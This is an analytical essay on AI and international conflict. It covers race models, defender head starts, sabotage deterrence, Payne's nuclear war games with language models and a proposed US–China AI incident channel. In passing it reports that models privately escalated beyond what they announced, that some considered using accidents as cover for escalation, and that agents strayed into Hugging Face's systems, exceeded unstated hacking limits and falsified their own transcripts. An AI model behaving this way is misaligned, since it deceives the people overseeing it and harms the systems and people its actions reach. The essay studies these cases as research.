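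*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes another way to settle a territorial dispute. If two countries trusted the same war simulator, they could let a simulated war decide who gets the territory instead of fighting a real one. But an accurate simulator would need information about secret weapons and plans, so both countries would have to trust whoever ran it to keep those secrets. Each would also have to believe that the other had supplied accurate information.

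### Races in which information can raise the risk

In Fearon's model, better information helps because the two sides can use it to agree on how to divide what they are disputing. Better information can do harm if they are racing to build the same technology and cannot agree to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety.

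Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on cutting corners on safety.

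If two teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level depends on its lead, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets its safety level at only 0.3, because the other team could overtake a more careful leader by dropping all its precautions. The risk of disaster is therefore 70%. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take larger risks.

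For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When enmity is high and skill matters a lot, the race is more dangerous if teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is likely only when both teams are weak. If each knows both, the winner will be reckless whenever their capabilities are close, which happens more often. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing both capabilities can make the race safer, as in the last row.

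The model assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this certainty with a probability:

P(A wins) = σ(m(k_A − k_B))

Here k is a country's capability minus its safety level, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for a model's ability. A larger m makes a lead more decisive. When A leads by 0.2 in k, it wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 30.

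Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when leads are very decisive. In one example with high enmity, this happens above about m = 6, where m measures how decisive a lead is. Below that, luck plays a larger part, so a country gains less by cutting corners. Countries that know they are close in capability then become much more careful, while those that know only their own capability respond more slowly.

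In the 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The US built up its own missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as a historical example of a race with private information, in which a country that thinks it is weak takes more risks. However, the Air Force thought it knew that the gap was large, and in the researchers' model a country that really knows the gap is large tends to compete less. The case is therefore better evidence that false claims can backfire than of how secrecy affects a race.

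The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is a clearer example of a public demonstration. The US government realised from the launch that it had underestimated Soviet progress, sped up its own satellite project, and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to match its predictions and could not measure m.

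Nobody can measure m for AI either. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers know how to make progress. A government that believes more computing reliably produces better AI may therefore think even a small lead will be decisive. Whether a lead of several months counts as small depends on how soon that government expects the race to end.

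Both race models also leave out safety agreements. Armstrong and colleagues point out that such agreements could let the teams avoid a race to the bottom, but that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for them. Secrecy could therefore prevent the teams from ending the race, even where it would make the race safer.

### Transparency and dangerous commitments

Transparency also affects which threats countries are willing to make. Clifton uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver then does better to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

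Clifton suggests that AI systems, or the people who control them, may rush to commit to carrying out threats before their rivals do. A country that monitors its rival closely might discover a doomsday device while it is being built and have time to object. But transparency can also encourage dangerous commitments, because actors have less reason to make commitments that their rivals can't see.

Clifton leaves open when transparency helps and when it does harm. The effect probably depends on when the other side learns about the system. If B learns that A is building a system that will retaliate automatically, the two can negotiate before A finishes it. If A reveals only the finished system, B has to give way or risk disaster. A government that wants to prevent such commitments would therefore learn more from early access to plans and prototypes than from a public demonstration.

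### A head start for defenders

A developer can also influence the balance between attackers and defenders by choosing who gets a new model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game in which the developer can release a model to everyone, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or withhold it from both. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software vulnerabilities.

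The defender has more to do than the attacker. It must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out the flaw from a patch the defender has shipped. In each weekly round, a step succeeds with a probability κ that depends on the player's AI model, so the step takes 1/κ weeks on average.

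With Mythos Preview's estimated rates, finding a flaw and writing an exploit takes the attacker

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

With the same model, the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch, so the attacker finishes first. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, with rates of 0.22 and 0.14, it needs almost 12 weeks, so the defender finishes first.

This difference leads to the paper's main result. When both sides move together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender is hardly better off. When only the defender has Mythos Preview, it suffers fewer attacks and less damage. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two vulnerabilities, the best head start in the paper's model is 24 weeks.

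Landolt and colleagues estimated the success rates by giving GPT-5.1 benchmark results and other evidence and having it answer as five kinds of security expert. When they varied the rates to reflect disagreement among the five experts, a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases for each new model. But the same AI model played all five experts, so they could share its errors, and their disagreement may understate the real uncertainty.

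The length of the head start also depends on how much each week of delay costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on this, so they tried a range of values. The figure of 24 weeks comes from a value at which a limited head start was best. With one vulnerability instead of two, the best head start was 12 weeks. The evidence for giving defenders some lead is therefore better than the evidence for any particular length.

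The model also assumes that the defender can see how far the attacker has got. Landolt and colleagues argue that this overstates the defender's strength but is not the reason a head start helps. They leave competition between developers for later work, although a rival could shorten the head start by publicly releasing an AI model nearly as good.

A country that can use a new model to defend its software may also be able to use it to attack a rival. Anthropic's partners in the US could use Mythos Preview to secure their software, but Anthropic blocked access for China. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the US government was also using the model to look for ways into Chinese systems, but could not test how useful it would be for this. Early access that protects one country's software may therefore widen the two governments' disagreement about their relative strength.

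### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Fearon also shows how a shift in power can cause war even if both sides agree about everything. Suppose a disputed territory yields 1 a year, and future income loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, so the territory is worth 10 in total. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, and fighting would cost it 1, so it can expect 4 from going to war. From next year, A's new technology will reduce B's chance of winning to 0.2.

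If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole of this year's income. After that, A will have no reason to give B more than about 0.1 a year, because B could get no more by fighting. Together these payments are worth 1.9 to B, which is less than it expects to get by attacking now, so it attacks. Both would prefer to share the income equally forever, but A cannot commit now to keep sharing once it is stronger.

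The result depends on how much stronger B thinks A will become. If B expected its chance to fall only to 0.45, A could offer it up to 4.15, and B could accept peace. A false belief that a rival's AI project will soon transform the balance of power could therefore lead to an attack on a project that posed little threat.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, suggests that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If a state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack, and the prospect of this would discourage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because both would be destroyed.

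For this to work, rivals must be able to tell when a project has become dangerous. Let d be the chance of sabotage if a state crosses the agreed limit, and f the chance if it does not. Sabotage costs the state L, and crossing the limit without being sabotaged gains it G. The state should stay within the limit if

(d − f) · L > G

Suppose a state loses L = 100 if its project is sabotaged and gains G = 50 by crossing the limit. If rivals sabotage 90% of the projects that cross the limit and 10% of those that do not, crossing it adds 80 to the state's expected loss. That is more than the gain of 50, so the threat works. If the rates are 60% and 30%, crossing adds only 30, and the threat fails. More frequent sabotage would not help if it hit projects within the limit as often as those beyond it, because obeying the limit would no longer protect a state.

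As in the search for software flaws, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when there is little to find. If only one of 20 projects crosses the limit, a method that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant projects would produce about two false alarms for every correct one.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 give reason to doubt that rivals could observe progress well enough. Outsiders compared the wrong version of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, and most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a model that outsiders could not test. Spies might learn more than public evaluators do, and they could also watch data centres and chip purchases. These are harder to hide than test results, but they reveal more about the size of a project than about what its models can do.

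*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the developers' security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project. That range may be narrow. Stronger security against thieves could also stop the project from being watched by the rivals whose threats are supposed to keep the peace. The paper adds that limits must be clear and that rivals must be able and willing to carry out their threats. It leaves open whether sabotage would work repeatedly against the same project.

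*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence requires everyone who matters to believe in it already, and there may always be someone who doesn't. That person might start a forbidden project without expecting a response, or mistake sabotage for the start of a war. The paper also warns that deterrence could escalate to nuclear conflict, though it acknowledges that a race without deterrence would raise the risk of escalation too.

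*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the common criticism that it calls for attacks on other countries' AI facilities. It presents MAIM as a situation that may soon exist because states already have the means and incentives to threaten rival projects, and it proposes ways to make that situation more stable. If this is right, rejecting MAIM would not remove the danger of sabotage. But a threat isn't necessarily a reliable deterrent. The claim that MAIM can prevent escalation applies only if states maintain it carefully, and they would have to do so while uncertain about one another's progress.

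The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker where each side expects to lose little from sabotage. In Fearon's model, large expected losses from conflict leave room for a deal even when the two sides disagree a lot about their chances of winning. With a stake of 100 and expected losses of 10 each, their estimates could differ by up to 0.2 and still leave room for a deal. If each side expected to lose only 2 from a cyberattack and the response, that limit would fall to 0.04. A greater risk that sabotage would lead to war would raise the expected losses and make both sides more cautious, but a mistake would then be far more dangerous.

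*Against racing to AGI* argues that even if deterrence worked at first, progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary. Large training runs may be relatively easy to sabotage, but if developers learn to build equally capable systems with fewer chips, rivals will have to find smaller projects and will have less time to judge them.

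## War games and the US–China channel: foreseeing behaviour in a crisis

Two governments may agree on what each other's AI systems can do but not know how those systems would act in a crisis. Because crises are rare, a government mostly sees a rival's system in calm conditions, such as everyday use and minor disputes. It has to assume that the system would behave much the same under pressure.

Even the state that uses the system may learn little about it. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) discusses AI systems that advise leaders on whether to go to war. If such a system misreads an enemy's troop movements and the leaders order a pre-emptive strike, nobody can find out what the enemy would otherwise have done. Each decision also typically involves a new enemy, so experience from earlier decisions may not apply. The enemy knows even less, because it sees what the leaders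 did but not whether they followed the system's advice.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can simulate as many crises as they can fund. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) extended this work by testing newer models in longer games, but it used a different design and so is not a replication.

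GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in games loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced an action and privately chose one, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

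The models chose from 30 actions. For the analysis, Payne scored these from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), but the models saw only written descriptions.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Action matched the announcement | 72–75% | 72–75% | 50% |
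| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The wins exclude the games that models played against themselves.

Claude's average does not show how its behaviour changed with the level of escalation. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels, but it went further than it had announced 70% of the time at middle levels and 60% of the time at high levels. A rival that had watched it only in minor disputes would have wrongly concluded that its announcements were reliable.

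In every game, at least one side used nuclear signalling, such as alerts or demonstrations. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing.

### How a deadline changed GPT-5.2's conduct

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against another model. The median of the highest escalation level it reached in each game was 175, which corresponds to nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, which is above an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack, and the share of its games that reached the level of tactical nuclear use rose from 17% to 100%. It reached all-out nuclear war twice but never chose it deliberately. Both times, a simulated accident raised an already extreme choice to the maximum level.

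GPT-5.2's opponents kept a memory of its conduct, weighted toward recent turns, but still misjudged it. In one game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced an escalation level of 350 but acted at 80. Gemini predicted a large conventional attack on turn 19, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

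Payne interprets such reversals as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. But in that game, on the final turn GPT-5.2 did what it had announced, so this doesn't show that it had planned to deceive Gemini. It may have become more aggressive because time was running out.

### What the games can and cannot predict

Losing a simulated war has no real consequences for a model, and a model that detects the simulation may play it like any other strategy game. The prompts also encouraged dramatic behaviour. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable, and one scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Every game ended with a winner, so the models may have treated a concession as a step towards defeat.

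GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models. It won six, but none of the four without a deadline. If the six wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, the probability of this would be about 3%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

There is also no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Payne, defence ministries are exploring AI as an aid to human judgement, and leaders can reject its advice. The rates in these games therefore do not estimate how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

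However, a single counterexample, GPT-5.2, is enough to refute the assumption that a model restrained in one setting will be restrained in another. The record from the other games was a poor guide, whether the deadline or something else in the scenario caused the change. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra nearly always obeyed an explicit limit on its hacking task but often went beyond an unstated one.

If a state relies on a commercial model for advice in a crisis, a rival may be able to buy access to the same model and simulate thousands of crises, with and without deadlines, to try to predict that advice. But the state would probably give the model its own instructions, tools and secret intelligence, any of which could change its advice.

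The rival could also provoke the real system and observe the response. Müller and colleagues describe a similar test from 1942, when American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese codeword "AF" meant Midway. They broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese confirmed the guess by reporting that AF was short of water. A small provocation might likewise reveal how a state responds to small provocations, but provoking it enough to learn how it behaves in a crisis could start one.

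### When the model changes every few months

What a rival learns about a system may apply to only one version of it. OpenAI released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within seven months of Payne's paper. Governments may switch models less often, but few would want to rely on an old model while a rival used a much better one.

Some of what the rival knows remains useful. The same people may still have to approve an attack, and they may trust the new system's advice about as much as the old one's. Models from one developer can also share habits, such as the goblins in GPT-5.1 and its successors. Payne sees striking parallels with an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. In that study, older OpenAI models stayed cooperative even when this badly hurt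 their results, and Google's model exploited cooperative opponents. These parallels are weak evidence that dispositions carry over, because they rest on general impressions of two very different games. The OpenAI parallel also holds for GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline.

The rival has to relearn how often the new model behaves in a given way and what triggers that behaviour. In OpenAI's test, Sol attacked a planted target and Astra did not, but in UK AISI's test, Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than Sol. Someone who knew Sol well could not have predicted that one behaviour would stop and the other would become more common.

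A rival can learn less about a system's behaviour if the state often replaces the model. Suppose the rival observes five minor confrontations a month and the system never escalates. After five years with the same model, the rival would have 300 observations, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the rate of escalation in such confrontations. If the state replaces the model every four months, the rival has only 20 observations of each version, and the limit is 15%.

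Counting the older models' records as partial evidence improves the estimate. If each observation loses a fixed share of its value with every replacement and keeps a share w, the total approaches

n/(1 − w)

where n is the number of observations of each version. With n = 20 and w = 0.5, the rival has the equivalent of 40 observations and a limit of 7.5%. With w = 0.9, it has the equivalent of 200 and a limit of 1.5%. But it doesn't know w, and can only estimate it by observing the new model. None of these figures covers a serious crisis, which the rival may never observe with any version.

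When a state replaces the model in its system, it can repeat its old tests on the new model within days, while its rival has to wait for new confrontations to see how the model behaves. Frequent replacement therefore gives the state more information about its system that the rival lacks. If the state doesn't announce the change, the rival may keep relying on a record that no longer applies.

### The channel announced in September 2026

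Governments can also try to reduce such uncertainty by talking. On 20 September 2026, after meeting China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had discussed risks including rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

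On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for such incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. They are almost identical, but the White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue" and schedules the exchange "in November".

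The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI ("super intelligence"), according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. This difference could allow one side to argue that an ordinary AI system is not "super intelligence" and so falls outside the agreement. That seems unlikely, because President Trump's administration uses the term for AI in general.

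The bigger problem is that neither side has specified how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, what information the two sides would share, or which agencies would run it.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about where the threshold might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country would probably be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a military network and broke nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's, though the other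 side could easily mistake the intrusion for spying or the first stage of an attack.

On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He still described the channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish.

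Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and their governments' accounts differed more than they had in September. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

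Bessent's wording varied too. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers both to "any military decisions" and to a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a person involved. The narrower version would let machines launch smaller operations without a person involved. Payne's games suggest that the more realistic danger is a leader following bad advice from an AI, which neither version would prevent.

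### How a notice could prevent a mistake

In Payne's games, a random accident sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. The affected player knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Some models considered using the resulting confusion as cover for deliberate escalation.

A government that finds another country's AI agent in its networks faces similar uncertainty. The agent may have strayed from its task, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or someone may have sent it. A notice can help if the government thinks a real attacker would be unlikely to send one. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

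odds of accident after notice = odds before × P(notice if accident) / P(notice if attack)

Suppose Chinese investigators find an American AI agent in a power company's network and put the chance of an accident at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They believe that the US would send a notice after 90% of accidents, but would send a false one in 10% of attacks. A notice would therefore multiply the odds of an accident by nine, to 9 to 4, and raise the chance to 69%.

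Now suppose that retaliating against an accident would cost China 100, while leaving an attack unanswered would cost it 50. If q is the chance of an accident, retaliation looks better when

(1 − q) · 50 > q · 100

which means when q is below a third. Without the notice, China would retaliate, and with it, China would wait. But if the investigators think an attacker would always claim that it was an accident, the notice lowers the chance of an accident slightly, to 18%, and China would retaliate anyway.

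A notice is therefore more convincing if sending it would ruin a real attack. If the US warns China before China has noticed anything, and supplies the addresses and stolen passwords the agent is using, China can shut the agent out, and a spy would have little reason to give up that access. Once China has found the agent, an attacker would lose almost nothing by making the same claim.

Such an early warning requires the developer to notice the intrusion first and tell its government at once. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI found out too late to give such a warning. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt that the system will work.

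Mistrust makes any notice less convincing. Less than two weeks before the US proposed the system, three of its agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious campaigns to copy American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Officials who believe the other government tolerates such conduct may also suspect it of lying about an accident.

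Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis. Regular notices about small incidents would show that the channel works and let each side check the other's claims. But honesty about small incidents is limited evidence of honesty about a large one. In Payne's games, Claude's announcements were reliable until the stakes rose.

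Logs of the agent's actions could support a notice, but they might also reveal how the system works or what else it can do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The recipient would also have to trust that nobody had altered the logs, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had falsified their own transcripts.
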